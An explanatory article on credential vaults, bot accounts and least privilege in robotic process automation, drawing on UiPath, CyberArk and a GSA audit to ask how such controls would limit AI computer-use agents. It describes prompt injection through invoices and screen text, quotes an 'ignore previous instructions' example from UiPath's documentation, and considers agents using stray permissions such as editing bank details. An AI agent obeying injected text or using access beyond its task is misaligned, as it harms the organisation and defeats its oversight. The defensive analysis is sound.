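# Bot accounts and stored credentials in robotic process automation as a model for limiting AI computer-use agents

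## What a bot account limits, and what the script limits

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out a fixed sequence of steps through the screens of existing applications, as a human user would. Organisations use it mostly for clerical work, such as entering data or reconciling two sets of records. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide from a network of US government staff who run such programmes, compares RPA to an Excel macro that works across the whole computer instead of inside one spreadsheet. Each automation is called a bot and consists only of its script.

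Computer-use agents now operate the same screens as RPA bots. A computer-use agent is an AI model that reads the screen and chooses clicks and keystrokes to carry out a task described in ordinary language, without a script. Organisations that have used RPA for years already have accounts, passwords and permission rules for software that signs in like an employee, and these controls are the obvious starting point for limiting an agent. Whether they will limit agents as well as they limited bots depends on how much the accounts restricted the bots and how much the scripts did.

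### How a bot signs in

An attended bot is one that a person starts and watches. It might fill in a form while a call-centre worker talks to a customer, and it usually runs under that worker's own login. An unattended bot runs on a schedule or trigger with nobody watching, and usually has its own account. UiPath, a vendor of RPA software, recommends this split in its documentation. A bot account is an ordinary entry for a bot in an organisation's directory of users, or in one application's list of users. US agencies call it a non-person entity account. The systems it logs in to treat it much like a person's account. The US General Services Administration (GSA) handles property, purchasing and shared technology for the federal government, and its rules, *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), count bots as regular users of the network.

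A bot account needs a password. Writing it into the script is a crude solution, because anyone who can read the script can then read the password. A credential vault avoids this. It stores passwords encrypted, releases them to approved software, changes them regularly and logs each release. GSA keeps its unattended bots' passwords in CyberArk, a commercial vault, so that the passwords change often. In UiPath, an administrator sets up the credentials for an unattended bot, and the developer's script only refers to them.

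Permissions determine what the account may do after signing in. Under the rule of least privilege, which is older than RPA, an account should hold only the permissions its work requires. In the classic statement of the rule, from 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the programs that hold it, which matters to auditors. The rule makes no exception for programs that behave predictably.

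Separation of duties means that no one account may perform two steps that together allow fraud, such as adding a supplier and paying it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar rule, in which a lock needs two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021) recommends least privilege and separation of duties for software workers, on much the same terms as for human workers.

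### The invoice bot

Consider a company that uses a bot to enter supplier invoices. The invoices arrive as PDF files. The accounts payable system, which records what the company owes and to whom, has a screen for entering them. The bot's script runs roughly like this:

1. Open the next file in the invoice folder.
2. Read the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount.
3. Look up the supplier in the accounts payable system. If the supplier is missing, move the file to a folder for a human clerk and return to step 1.
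4. Open the invoice entry screen, type in the four values and save.

The bot needs an account for this, and the system administrator gives it the role that the human clerks already have. That role lets clerks look up suppliers and enter invoices. It also lets them edit a supplier's record, including bank details, because they sometimes have to correct one. This right is dangerous because anyone who has it can replace a supplier's account number with their own and wait for the next payment run. The bot doesn't need it, but the clerk role already existed, and building a narrower one would have taken time.

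By Saltzer and Schroeder's rule this account is too broad. Even so, the bot will not touch anyone's bank details, because no line of the script opens that screen. What the bot can do is the overlap of two sets. Let P be the actions in the accounts payable system that the account permits, and S the actions there that the script contains:

- P = {look up supplier, enter invoice, edit bank details}
- S = {look up supplier, enter invoice}
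- P ∩ S = {look up supplier, enter invoice}

The account's permissions also guard against errors in the script. If a developer mistakenly adds a step that approves a payment, the system refuses it because approval is not in P.

The Federal RPA Community of Practice wrote that, from a strict compliance standpoint, bots are less risky than human users because they "can only do what they are programmed to do". It worried more about their access to data and their volume of work, since a bot with flawed logic may repeat an error over tens of thousands of transactions. That worry is fair, because a script determines which kinds of action a bot takes but doesn't ensure that each one is right, so the invoice bot will enter forged invoices as well as genuine ones.

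The accounts payable system enforces P against whoever signs in, but it does not enforce S, which depends only on the program that holds the login. So a thief who steals the password gets all of P, bank details included, and so does a developer who can slip a new step into the script. Much of bot practice exists to prevent both kinds of misuse. The vault protects the password. To protect the script, the Federal RPA Community of Practice recommends that different people develop, test and operate each bot, that nobody make ad hoc changes to a bot in live use, and that the administrator who runs the live bots have no access to the environment where developers write them.

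UiPath warns that a user can get around an attended bot's script without stealing credentials or reprogramming the bot. Suppose the bot both submits and approves expense reports, and signs in with the rights to do so. The employee watching it could pause it just after login and approve any report. UiPath therefore says that an attended bot must not have permission to do anything its user could not do alone, and it assigns approvals to unattended bots, which run with no user present. The script in this example is harmless, but once someone else takes over the signed-in session, only the account's permissions limit what that person can do.

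### An agent under the same account

Suppose the company replaces the bot with a computer-use agent and instructs it to enter this week's invoices. The company keeps the same account, vault and clerk role, so P is unchanged, but S is gone because the agent has no fixed list of steps. The agent might use any permission it can reach on the screen, including by clicking the edit button on the supplier's record.

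An AI agent might update the bank account on file because an invoice shows a different one, as a conscientious clerk might well do. Or it might follow a line of text in the invoice as if it were an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Both can happen without anyone stealing a password or altering a program.

The lack of a script is also why a company would want an agent. A bot can break when a screen changes, so the Federal RPA Community of Practice tells RPA offices to find out about system updates in advance. An agent can look for a button that has moved. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) describes the move from RPA to agents as a shift from deterministic rule execution to probabilistic reasoning, in which agents can attempt tasks that RPA could not handle, with varying success.

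Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared a script and an agent that used the same login. Both automated a task that a breast specialist in Brazil had been doing by hand: signing in to a laboratory's web portal and downloading her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports. She let both programs use her credentials, so both had the same access to the portal. Over two rounds a week apart, the programs came across 314 items that they should not have downloaded, including duplicates and pre-operative letters with names similar to those of the reports. The script downloaded 5 of these items and the agent downloaded 11. The script also downloaded all 142 reports the doctor wanted, while the agent missed 5.

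The login prevented none of those 16 unwanted downloads, because the doctor's account could open every item. The more useful difference is that Schulz and colleagues could find and fix a cause of the script's errors. They found in its logs that it sometimes picked the wrong frame of the web page, corrected the code and saw no further errors from that cause. For the agent's errors, they could offer only a possible explanation, that a model interprets a report probabilistically.

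The error counts deserve little weight because the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and now old model, and nobody was trying to mislead it. The agent was also partly scripted. Its designers wrote fixed code to filter exams, capture each file and check for duplicates, and the agent called that code when it needed it. This restores part of S, but only for the steps that code covers. The agent still chose its own way around the portal, and its prompt for each patient contained the doctor's login details.

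Telling an AI agent to enter invoices and never edit bank details may not limit it as reliably as the script did. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that even when developers train a model never to do something, the guarantee is statistical, and holds with a probability that depends on the input and the surrounding context. If a check correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows. The invoice script could not open the bank details screen at all unless someone changed it.

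### Where a policy for an agent would come from

If the script is gone and an instruction is a weak substitute, the remaining option is to narrow P until it fits the task. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this is harder for agents than for ordinary software. A security policy defines what an untrusted program may do, and it has usually come from either the program's developer or an analysis of its code. Android apps allow both. The developer builds an app for a fixed set of jobs, selects its permissions from Android's list and presents them to the user at installation. Anyone who doubts that the app needs a permission can examine the code to see what that permission is for.

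An AI agent often has no developer in this sense, only a user who types a request and may have no security expertise. It also has no fixed program to analyse, because a language model, as the researchers put it, "represents all possible programs at once".

In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to say that the job is done. A least-privilege policy would let the agent open that page and write in the comment box, and would deny it everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now has to read the page but no longer needs to write on it, so the old policy is wrong. The system must derive a new policy from the user's one-sentence request, when the agent's working text already includes whatever strangers have written on the page.

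Software that works through the screen is even harder to limit, because a policy has to refer to meaningful actions, and a click or keystroke means little by itself. The same click in the same spot might save an invoice on one screen and a new bank account number on another. Christodorescu and colleagues call rules about clicks and keystrokes brittle. They point to ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages a browser sends to a website, which would differ between the two clicks.

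This applies less to the invoice desk than to a personal assistant that gets a new request every few minutes. The invoice task is the same each week, and the company has an administrator who could write down what the task requires, an option that Christodorescu and colleagues raise for enterprises. An administrator who did so would remove the right to edit bank details from the role, as least privilege already required. P would then be no larger than the old overlap, and the absence of a script would matter much less.

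Two difficulties remain. The first is that the company may have bought the agent to handle exceptions, such as a supplier who really has changed banks, in which case the agent sometimes needs the dangerous right. Task scoping tries to address this by granting a permission for one task and withdrawing it afterwards. The second is proving that a right will go unused. An auditor could read the bot's four steps and conclude that it did not use the extra right. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority, roughly the effects it can bring about, and defines bounds that include behavioural ones. The script gave the bot a behavioural bound, but the auditor has only the agent's permissions to go on, so the cautious assumption is that the agent may use all of them.

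Some bot practices should carry over easily to AI agents. A separate account lets people see in the log which software acted, and a vault can change a password on schedule, whether a script or an AI agent uses the account. Other practices may have been safe only because a person could read the script, and giving a bot a role designed for a clerk is plainly one of these. The design of bot platforms, a US agency's experience with its own rules, newer AI products and experiments on agents can each help show how much of bot practice depended on the script.

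## How UiPath and CyberArk give an unattended bot its login

Suppose the company runs its invoice bot on UiPath every morning at six, with nobody at the machine. The bot needs a Windows login to open a desktop before it can click on anything, and a separate login for the accounts payable system. UiPath can supply both from CyberArk, the vault that GSA also uses.

A UiPath program called the robot runs the scripts on the bot's machine. Orchestrator, UiPath's central server, starts each job and supplies what it needs, including passwords from the vault. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has bought CyberArk and renamed it Idira, but according to UiPath's *Managing credential stores*, Orchestrator's menus still use the old name.

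### Storing the Windows password

An administrator creates an account for the bot in the company's Windows directory, such as CORP\invoicebot. Someone with access to the CyberArk vault then adds the domain, username and password to a safe, a container with its own list of members.

Orchestrator must be able to read that safe. UiPath's *Integrating credential stores* tells the vault administrator to register Orchestrator in CyberArk as an application, identified by a client certificate, a file that proves which server is calling. The administrator then adds Orchestrator as a member of the safe, with the right to list and retrieve its accounts. Since these rights cover the whole safe, an attacker who took over Orchestrator could probably retrieve every password in it. A company can reduce that risk by giving the bots their own safe.

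The administrator enters the username CORP\invoicebot in Orchestrator, but no password. According to UiPath, Orchestrator searches CyberArk for an entry that matches the account and retrieves the password when needed.

### One morning's run

1. At six o'clock a timer in Orchestrator starts the invoice job and assigns it to a machine with free capacity.
2. Orchestrator finds the entry for CORP\invoicebot in CyberArk and retrieves the password.
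3. Orchestrator sends the username and password to the robot on that machine. They travel with the heartbeat, a regular exchange of signals between the robot and Orchestrator.
4. The robot's background service logs on to Windows as CORP\invoicebot and opens a desktop. The service can do this because it runs as Local System, a built-in Windows account with an administrator's rights over the machine.
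5. The script starts on that desktop, with the rights of CORP\invoicebot and not those of the service.
6. The script requests the accounts payable login from Orchestrator, types it into the login screen and begins entering invoices.
7. When the job ends, the service logs CORP\invoicebot off.

For step 6, the developer uses a ready-made building block described in UiPath's *Get Credential / Get Orchestrator Credential* and gives it the name of a credential asset. A credential asset is a username and password that an administrator has stored through Orchestrator. The password can also be stored in CyberArk. The request for the credential includes the robot's identity, so Orchestrator can refuse it if that robot has no access to the asset.

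The bot uses three identities in the course of this run, and each has its own permissions:

| Identity | Where an administrator sets it up | What its permissions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Robot account | Orchestrator | Which scripts the bot may run and which stored credentials it may read |
| Windows account | The company's directory | Files, programs and network drives |
| Application account | The accounts payable system | Looking up suppliers, entering invoices, editing bank details |

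The set P in the invoice example belongs to the application account, so an administrator could severely restrict the robot account and the Windows account and still leave the bot able to change a supplier's bank details.

### Folders and roles

In UiPath, a robot account is an Orchestrator account that belongs to software instead of a person. Orchestrator keeps scripts, credential assets and other resources in folders. Before a robot account can run the invoice script, an administrator must add the account to the script's folder and give it a role there, which is a named set of permissions. The folder also needs machines to run the script. A robot account that belongs only to the payroll folder can't run the invoice script or read the accounts payable password.

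How much protection this gives depends on how finely the administrator divides the folders. Suppose one finance folder holds the invoice script, a payment approval script and the credentials for both, and one robot account can read everything in it. Because a script retrieves a credential by name, a developer could change one line of the invoice script to fetch the approver's login. Even if the accounts payable system limits one account to entering invoices and another to approving payments, a single bot could then use both, which would defeat separation of duties.

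Separate folders with separate robot accounts would prevent this. UiPath's *Get Secret* also describes a narrower limit for secrets that are not global: a script can read one only if someone has assigned it to the robot running the script. Administrators can also restrict which folders use a credential store, the connection to the vault, but according to UiPath's *Credential Stores*, every folder can use a store by default.

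### When the password changes

When CyberArk changes the bot's password, any stolen copy of the old one stops working. Nobody has to update the bot, because Orchestrator retrieves the new password from the vault.

However, UiPath warns that the new password may take a few minutes to reach Orchestrator, because the CyberArk software that answers Orchestrator's requests keeps a temporary copy, or cache, of the password. If the invoice job starts before then, the robot may try the old password and fail to log on.

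The delay can be longer in other products that use CyberArk. In *CyberArk credential provider and CacheRefreshInterval timing issues with SL1 polling frequency* (2024), a user of a network monitoring system describes a cache that refreshes every 25 minutes, while the vault may change the password at any time within its permitted window. A script can also add a delay. By default, UiPath's credential step sends every request to Orchestrator, but a developer can set it to keep the value for the whole run, or for 24 hours in older Windows projects.

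One way around the problem is to give the software two accounts and alternate between them. In *Accelerator DualAccounts*, a set of instructions for configuring CyberArk, the vault waits for a grace period (six minutes in the example) before it changes the inactive account's password, so that programs have time to switch to the active account. But the company then has to review two accounts with the same permissions.

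Changing a password generally doesn't affect a session that is already open. If the bot misbehaves after signing in, somebody has to stop the job or disable the account.

### Where the password becomes readable

A login screen needs the actual characters of the password, so some program has to hold them in readable form. Usually, Orchestrator gets the password from the vault and passes it to the robot. UiPath's *Managing credential proxies* describes an alternative called a disconnected proxy, a separate service from which the robot collects the password directly. This would suit a company that uses Orchestrator as a cloud service and doesn't want its passwords to pass through UiPath's servers, though the password still ends up on the bot's machine.

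The script itself receives the accounts payable password. UiPath's credential step returns it as a SecureString, a data type from Microsoft's programming tools meant to make sensitive text harder to expose. UiPath's *ST-SEC-008*, which describes a check in the company's development program, recommends typing the password only with a step made for secure text and keeping it within as small a part of the script as possible.

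A malicious developer could ignore that advice. In *Security/Password Issues & Long-term Strategy*, a discussion on UiPath's user forum, one contributor says reviewers need to make sure that a script does not type its passwords into Notepad and email them. A contributor to another discussion there, *Credentials and Password Security*, argues that giving a developer's bot a way to type a password also gives the developer a way to see it. That seems right, because the script must be able to put the password into a text box, and the developer chooses which one.

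Using SecureString does little to change this. In *'Send SMTP Mail Message' Password*, a forum contributor who appears to work for UiPath points out that Microsoft now discourages its use because it adds little security in most cases. Passwords can also leak by accident. In *Value of Securestring variable output in plain text if err occurs*, the user robb.franck reported that when UiPath checked a secure value it had typed and the check failed, the error message and log files showed the value in plain text. UiPath may have since fixed that fault, but the forum argument about text boxes applies to any version.

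Power Automate, Microsoft's RPA product, has much the same limitation. Microsoft's *Sensitive variables* explains that when a developer marks a variable as sensitive, the design screen hides its value and the run logs omit it. The script can still use the value, which it needs to log in. The setting protects the password from someone looking at the screen or the logs, but it does not stop a developer from writing a script that copies it.

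### Developers, operators and vault administrators

Since the script can reveal the password, companies try to ensure that whoever writes it never runs it with the real password. The forum contributors recommend that the developer work in a test environment with only test credentials. The script refers to an asset by name, such as AP_Login. That name points to a dummy account in the test environment and to the real account in live use.

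A reviewer then reads the script, and an operator who did not help write it installs it for live use. The vault administrator enters the real password and does not need to handle scripts. To get the password, a developer would have to get a malicious step past the reviewer, and an operator would need a way to install an unreviewed script. UiPath's *Deployment and Configuration Considerations* recommends similar precautions against what it calls a malicious developer, including code review before release and control over every package added to Orchestrator.

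A company can largely undo this separation through ordinary configuration choices, such as giving developers Orchestrator's administrator role in the live system. That role includes the right to create and change connections to the vault.

A company can also divide Orchestrator into tenants, which are separate areas with their own users and robots, and use one for testing and another for live work. UiPath warns that if two tenants connect to CyberArk with the same application ID, safe and folder name, each can access the other's stored credentials. A developer confined to the test tenant might then be able to get live passwords.

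The bot's machine also needs protection. *Deployment and Configuration Considerations* describes a set-up in which the robot proves its identity to Orchestrator with a shared key that only the machine's administrator can read. Someone with administrator rights on that machine could use the key to impersonate other robots, so CORP\invoicebot should be an ordinary Windows user, especially if an AI agent will be working on its desktop.

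### What the vault leaves untouched

The vault protects the password but doesn't control what the account can do after login. Even if CyberArk changed the accounts payable bot's password every night and recorded each time it was released, the bot could still edit bank details after signing in.

UiPath's instructions for CyberArk use uipath\administrator as an example of a domain username. If that is an administrator account, the vault would keep its password as safe as any other, but the bot would work with an administrator's rights.

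The invoice bot has standing access to edit bank details, meaning it holds that permission all the time, whether or not its current task needs it. Palo Alto Networks, the vault's new owner, promises in *Idira* (2026) to replace "static, always-on access" with permissions that an account receives only when it needs them, for people, machines and AI agents alike. This is a sales claim, not evidence of how well the product works, but it concerns standing access, which storing passwords cannot fix.

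### UiPath's own screen agent

UiPath also sells a computer-use agent, ScreenPlay. UiPath's *Overview* gives "find the invoice from last month and download it" as an example of a goal a user might set. ScreenPlay can run on different models, and the default is OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

ScreenPlay appears to work under the same accounts as a bot. UiPath describes it as a single step that a developer adds to an ordinary script, inside the step that opens an application or browser. It would therefore act on the desktop the robot has already opened, with the rights of CORP\invoicebot and any application account the script has signed in to. This is an inference from how the product fits together, but UiPath supports this by stating on its product page that Orchestrator manages ScreenPlay's credentials.

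Maestro is UiPath's product for running longer processes that can include AI agents. UiPath's *Setting up robot account access* says that a Maestro process "uses the same concepts as a robot in terms of permissions". An administrator creates a robot account for the process in the relevant folder and assigns that account the Automation User role. UiPath is also previewing a feature, described in *Agents and Functions on Local Robots*, that lets companies run AI agents on the unattended robots they already host.

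UiPath's *Best practices* calls for a "maximally deterministic, minimally agentic workflow". For the invoice job, that means using scripted steps wherever the screens are stable and ScreenPlay only where scripts keep breaking. Each ScreenPlay step should cover two or three closely related actions. The guide warns that every such step is a place "where behavior stops being guaranteed".

For the invoice bot, a developer might script the login and the supplier lookup, then use ScreenPlay only to fill in an entry screen that often changes. The model would then not need the password. But while filling in that screen, ScreenPlay could also open the bank details screen in the same application. UiPath lets developers cap the number of actions in a ScreenPlay step, mainly to stop endless loops, but changing a bank account number might take only a few clicks.

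Code review also becomes less useful, because the instruction given to ScreenPlay doesn't show exactly what the agent will click. UiPath offers a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which developers can attach to the job always, never or only after a failure. The last setting is risky because if the agent entered the invoice but also changed the supplier's bank details, the job might count as a success and have no record attached.

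UiPath also says on its product page that ScreenPlay is secure against prompt injection. UiPath's *ScreenPlay Variable Security* describes a narrower protection for values that the script inserts into the agent's instructions. In its example, a field that should contain a customer's name also contains a command to ignore previous instructions and click a button. With the protection on, ScreenPlay treats the command as plain text. The protection relies on a language model and sometimes blocks harmless values, so UiPath lets developers turn it off but advises them never to do so in live use.

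This feature would help if the script copied a supplier's name from a forged invoice into the agent's instructions. It would not catch a command that the agent reads directly from the screen, because that command does not pass through a variable.

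## How the US General Services Administration credentialed its bots, and what auditors found

GSA runs bots on UiPath and keeps their passwords in CyberArk, like the company in the invoice example. By December 2022, it had 119 bots in use and had retired another 24. The agency has published its rules for these bots, and its auditors have reported publicly on how well it followed them.

The rules are in GSA's RPA security guide, CIO-IT Security-19-97. Revision 3, dated February 2023, applies to every GSA office that develops or uses bots. No bot may run on an employee's own workstation. Attended bots run on virtual desktops, which are Windows sessions on a central server. Unattended bots run on one of two central platforms, only one of which uses UiPath.

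### Whose login each bot uses

Each attended bot at GSA has a custodian, who starts it, supplies its login and signs rules of behaviour. Some applications accept GSA's single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once for many systems. The bot enters those applications on the custodian's behalf. For others it may need a username and password, which Windows encrypts on the hard drive in Credential Manager, its built-in password store.

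The encryption is meant to keep out other users of the machine, but GSA notes that any program running as the custodian can read the store. This matters little for a bot, because its script retrieves only the passwords it needs. Windows would also treat a computer-use agent on the same desktop as the custodian. If the agent could open other programs, it might retrieve every password in the store, including those for systems unrelated to its task, without having to break any protection.

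An attended bot also uses its custodian's permissions rather than its own, so nobody can narrow the bot's access without narrowing the custodian's too. The application's log will normally show the custodian's name whether the custodian or the bot did the work.

An unattended bot gets a separate account in GSA's Windows directory. GSA gives the account only the permissions it needs, and lets several bots share an account if they need the same permissions. A bot with elevated permissions, meaning more than a standard user has, must use a separate account. Each elevated account serves a single process unless the security manager for RPA explicitly approves an exception.

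When bots share an account, GSA has fewer accounts to create and review, and at first no bot has more access than it needs. But if a developer later changes one of two bots sharing an account so that it needs a new permission, both get that permission unless somebody splits the account. If GSA then retires the bot that needed it, the account stays open for the other bot, possibly with the extra permission still attached. A log entry under a shared account also doesn't show which bot acted, although an investigator could compare its time with the platform's record of jobs.

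Purdue University's *RPA Guidelines* take the opposite approach and give each robot its own account. GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2026) for access control, which covers accounts of all kinds, is also hard to reconcile with sharing, because it requires unique account identifiers and bans shared accounts. That ban may be aimed at people who share a login, but accountability is also a reason to give bots separate accounts.

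Sharing an account would be riskier for AI agents than for bots. Agents don't follow scripts, so either of two agents on one account could use a permission that an administrator had added for the other.

GSA also uses an allow list. If a bot on one of the central platforms needs a website, the project team must file a request to have the site allowed. If the platform enforces the list, it would restrict which sites an AI agent could visit as firmly as it does for a bot, but it would not restrict what the agent did on a permitted site.

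GSA allows AI in RPA only by exception, with approval from both the RPA security manager and the agency's chief information security officer. GSA warns that a project using AI may also require changes to the system's security plan, the controls around the AI and the approval forms. The standard forms are based on the assumption that a reviewer can find out in advance what the software will do.

### Fitting permissions to a recording

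Before a GSA bot goes live, the project team records a video of it working, with a voice-over describing each action. The team also extracts the workflow, the sequence of steps in the bot's script. The RPA security officer receives both, along with a design document that contains screenshots and diagrams of where data goes.

A questionnaire then sorts bots by risk into simple and complex. The security officer alone can approve a simple bot. For a complex bot, the owner of every system it will enter must agree, and the security manager gives final approval.

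If a complex bot has its own account, the security officer uses the video and the workflow extract to "validate and correct the specific access permissions required". GSA describes this step only for complex bots, though it requires the same kind of video for simple ones.

The invoice bot shows how the comparison would work. In the video, the bot looks up suppliers and enters invoices. Its account can also edit bank details. Because neither the video nor the workflow extract includes that action, the security officer has that permission removed. The account's permissions, P, then match the script's actions, S.

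The security officer needs both the video and the workflow extract because each can show something the other omits. A video of an ordinary morning might not include an invoice from an unknown supplier, so a viewer would not learn that the bot moves such files to a folder. The extract includes that branch even if the bot did not use it that day. The video shows which screens the bot opens, which may be hard to tell from a list of steps.

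This method works only if later runs follow the steps the reviewer saw. GSA tries to ensure this by requiring a new review whenever a modification changes a bot's approved security posture, and new approval for a connection to a new system. As long as the script and the screens stay the same, one workflow extract covers every future run, including rare branches.

A computer-use agent has no complete workflow to extract. The video would show one route through the task, and the agent might take a different one the next day with the same invoices. Its route depends on its instructions, the model and the text on the screen. A vendor could update the model without the agency editing anything, so it is unclear what should trigger a new review.

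Recording more runs helps, but rare cases remain a problem. Suppose one invoice in 200 requires a genuine change of bank details, and the team records the agent processing 50 invoices. If such cases occur independently, the chance that the team sees none of them is

(1 − 1/200)^50 ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

If the administrator then removes the right to edit bank details, the agent will be unable to handle the first genuine change, but leaving the right in place to be safe also gives it to the agent for the other 199 invoices. With a scripted bot, a reviewer reading the script would find the rare branch before the bot ran.

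An administrator could still help limit an agent by recording the ordinary work, granting the agent only the permissions that work required, and having a human clerk handle anything the system blocked. The accounts payable system would enforce that limit whatever steps the agent took.

### What the auditors examined

*GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) reports an audit that GSA's Office of Inspector General, which is independent of the agency's management, conducted from October 2022 to March 2024. The auditors examined whether the RPA programme followed federal policy and GSA's own rules, in particular the March 2020 RPA guide (Revision 2).

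The auditors selected 20 of the 119 active bots by judgment, not at random. Bots used 21 GSA systems in all, and the selected bots used 16 of them. The auditors read the security plan for each of those 16 systems, but they caution that the sample doesn't support conclusions about the rest. They also examined the access records for all 24 retired bots and interviewed officials and staff.

GSA's rules included three checks on bots that were already in use:

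- Baseline monitoring was supposed to alert managers if a bot was accessing, reading, writing or moving more data than GSA had authorised. GSA never developed the ability to do it.
- Custodians were supposed to review their bots' activity logs every week for errors in logic or processing. GSA never gave them access to the logs.
- The RPA programme was supposed to review each bot's security controls and activities every year before approving it for continued use. It did not complete these reviews.

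Baseline monitoring may have been hard to build, but giving custodians access to a log should have been much easier. They never had that access, which suggests that nobody was checking whether the weekly reviews took place.

These failures would be more serious with AI agents, because much of the evidence about an agent exists only in the record of what it did.

Baseline monitoring judges software by its activity and needs no script, so it could be used on agents as well as bots. Under Revision 3, a developer should describe an unattended bot's expected run time, how often it runs, its average number of file reads and writes, and the most data it might publish. A few test runs could give reasonable figures for a bot. An agent's activity would probably vary more, so the limits would have to be looser or there would be more false alarms.

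Even tight limits would miss some of the worst actions. An agent that replaced one supplier's bank account number might make only one extra change among several hundred that morning, and its run time and the amount of data it handled would look normal. Detecting this requires checking which fields the agent changed as well as how much it did.

### The requirements GSA dropped

RPA managers told the auditors that many of the security requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the guide. In February 2023, about four months after the audit began, GSA published Revision 3 of the guide. The GSA Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had eliminated the three checks and weakened the requirement to update the security plans of systems that bots used.

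| Earlier requirement | What the auditors found | What remains in Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | GSA never developed it | Developers describe expected behaviour "where possible and practical", with no stated duty to compare the bot's activity with it |
| Weekly log review | Custodians could not see the logs | No weekly review |
| Annual review of each bot | GSA did not complete the reviews | An annual review of privacy documents and, for complex bots, a review of changes that could affect security |
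| Security plan updates | None of the 16 plans met the requirement | "Suggested actions" |

"Eliminated" is slightly too strong for two of these, because GSA kept sections headed "Baseline Attributes" and "Bot Annual Review". Each bot's approval also expires when the authorisation of the whole RPA platform does, and someone must then review the bot again. But the auditors were right about the substance, because writing down a bot's expected run time does not alert anyone when the bot exceeds it.

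The auditors objected that GSA had changed its guide for bots in reaction to their questions, without fully assessing what the bots needed. That objection is persuasive, because once GSA had deleted the requirement to monitor bots, a later auditor checking compliance with the guide would have had no failure to report. There is still a case for dropping rules that nobody follows, since they can lead outsiders to believe that protection exists when it does not, and deleting them did not immediately make GSA's bots less secure.

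A system security plan describes the controls that protect a system and the data that flows in and out of it. The auditors found that none of the 16 plans met the RPA guide's requirements. Ten did not list and authorise access by bot accounts. Seven did not mention bots at all, so anyone relying on those plans could not have known from them that bots were signing in.

The RPA guide may have allowed some of these gaps. According to the guide's revision history, GSA stopped requiring plan updates for simple bots in March 2020, and the auditors did not report how many of their 20 bots were simple. But GSA's separate access control rules required plans to cover bot accounts, and ten plans did not.

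Revision 3 is unclear about what a system owner must do. The heading of the relevant appendix calls the plan updates suggested actions, and the opening sentence leaves them to the judgment of the system's staff. But the appendix later states that the system description "must include a listing of all Bots", and another part of the guide makes system owners responsible for verifying the updates.

RPA managers told the auditors that making sure other teams updated their plans was beyond their scope, resources and authority. Their objection was reasonable because each system has its own owner, but the RPA programme was best placed to know which bots accessed which systems. The chief information security officer and the RPA security manager later agreed that the programme should track the updates.

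An agency that wants to use AI agents needs the same information. *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, an opinion piece by Kovalsky, an employee of the security vendor Netskope, describes guidance that US and allied security agencies published in May 2026. According to Kovalsky, the guidance's core instruction is to know exactly what an agent can reach before giving it access, and to update that inventory as the agent's reach changes. GSA's security plans lacked such an inventory even for bots whose routes developers had written down in advance.

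### Access that outlived the bots

GSA had assigned 56 custodians to the 24 retired bots. The GSA Office of Inspector General found that the agency did not remove access for 55 of them within 14 days of the bot's retirement. Two custodians kept access for more than four months to a bot that had handled personal information, including social security numbers. Seven others kept access for almost ten months to a bot with similar data. Eight custodians still had access to a retired bot when the auditors checked, and GSA promptly removed their access once notified.

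Thirteen developers had written the retired bots. According to the RPA programme's director, GSA had not removed the developers' access to any of those bots or to the systems and data the bots used. The systems held personal, financial and procurement-sensitive information.

The director said nobody had considered how to retire a bot when setting up the programme. Managers had requested the removal of custodians' access through informal channels and kept poor records. They could not document the removal for three custodians, and some of their removal records did not name any custodians. In June 2023 GSA introduced a 30-day deadline for removing custodians' access, but the deadline did not cover developers and was not part of the RPA guide.

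GSA objected that its access control rules set 14 days as the deadline for notifying account managers, not for removing access. Its current access control guide, from 2026, supports this. The guide allows 14 days for the notification and, separately, 30 days for disabling accounts in certain categories, such as those no longer associated with a user. So the figure of 55 may overstate how many removals broke the rules. But the objection does not seem to excuse delays of four or ten months, or the failure to remove the developers' access at all.

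GSA also replied that it disables bots promptly when it no longer needs them, which reduces the risk. Disabling a bot would stop a former custodian from running it, but would not stop a custodian or developer from signing in directly to a system the bot had used.

The finding concerns access held by people. The auditors also analysed records for the retired bots' own accounts but reported no finding about them, so the audit is not evidence that GSA left bot accounts open.

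A script cannot prevent this failure, and replacing it with an AI agent would not make the failure less likely. A company has to record who may run an agent, who may change its instructions, and what access each person received for that purpose. When the company retires the agent, it has to withdraw all of that access. This is especially hard when the software runs under an employee's own login, because a permission the employee received only to run the software may look the same in the directory as one needed for other work.

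### Whether an AI agent's operator could use GSA's defence

GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but not entirely with their finding. The report's introduction had warned that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. In part of its reply, GSA said its controls made such an undetected mass deletion "technically impossible" and did not allow a bot to delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so".

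The GSA Office of Inspector General replied that the warning was background and not an audit finding. The warning came from the Federal RPA Community of Practice's guide to the general risks of RPA programmes, so the auditors had not tested whether it applied to GSA.

Even for a bot, the second claim offers only limited reassurance. It rules out one kind of accident, in which a bot that has no deletion step starts deleting things. But a bot can also do damage by following its program exactly. If a developer means to program a bot to delete draft invoices more than 90 days old but reverses the comparison, the bot will delete the recent drafts and keep the old ones, and thousands of records could be lost.

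The operator of a computer-use agent cannot make even that limited claim, because the agent has no fixed steps. The operator could say that the agent's instructions forbade deletion, but instructions are not a technical limit.

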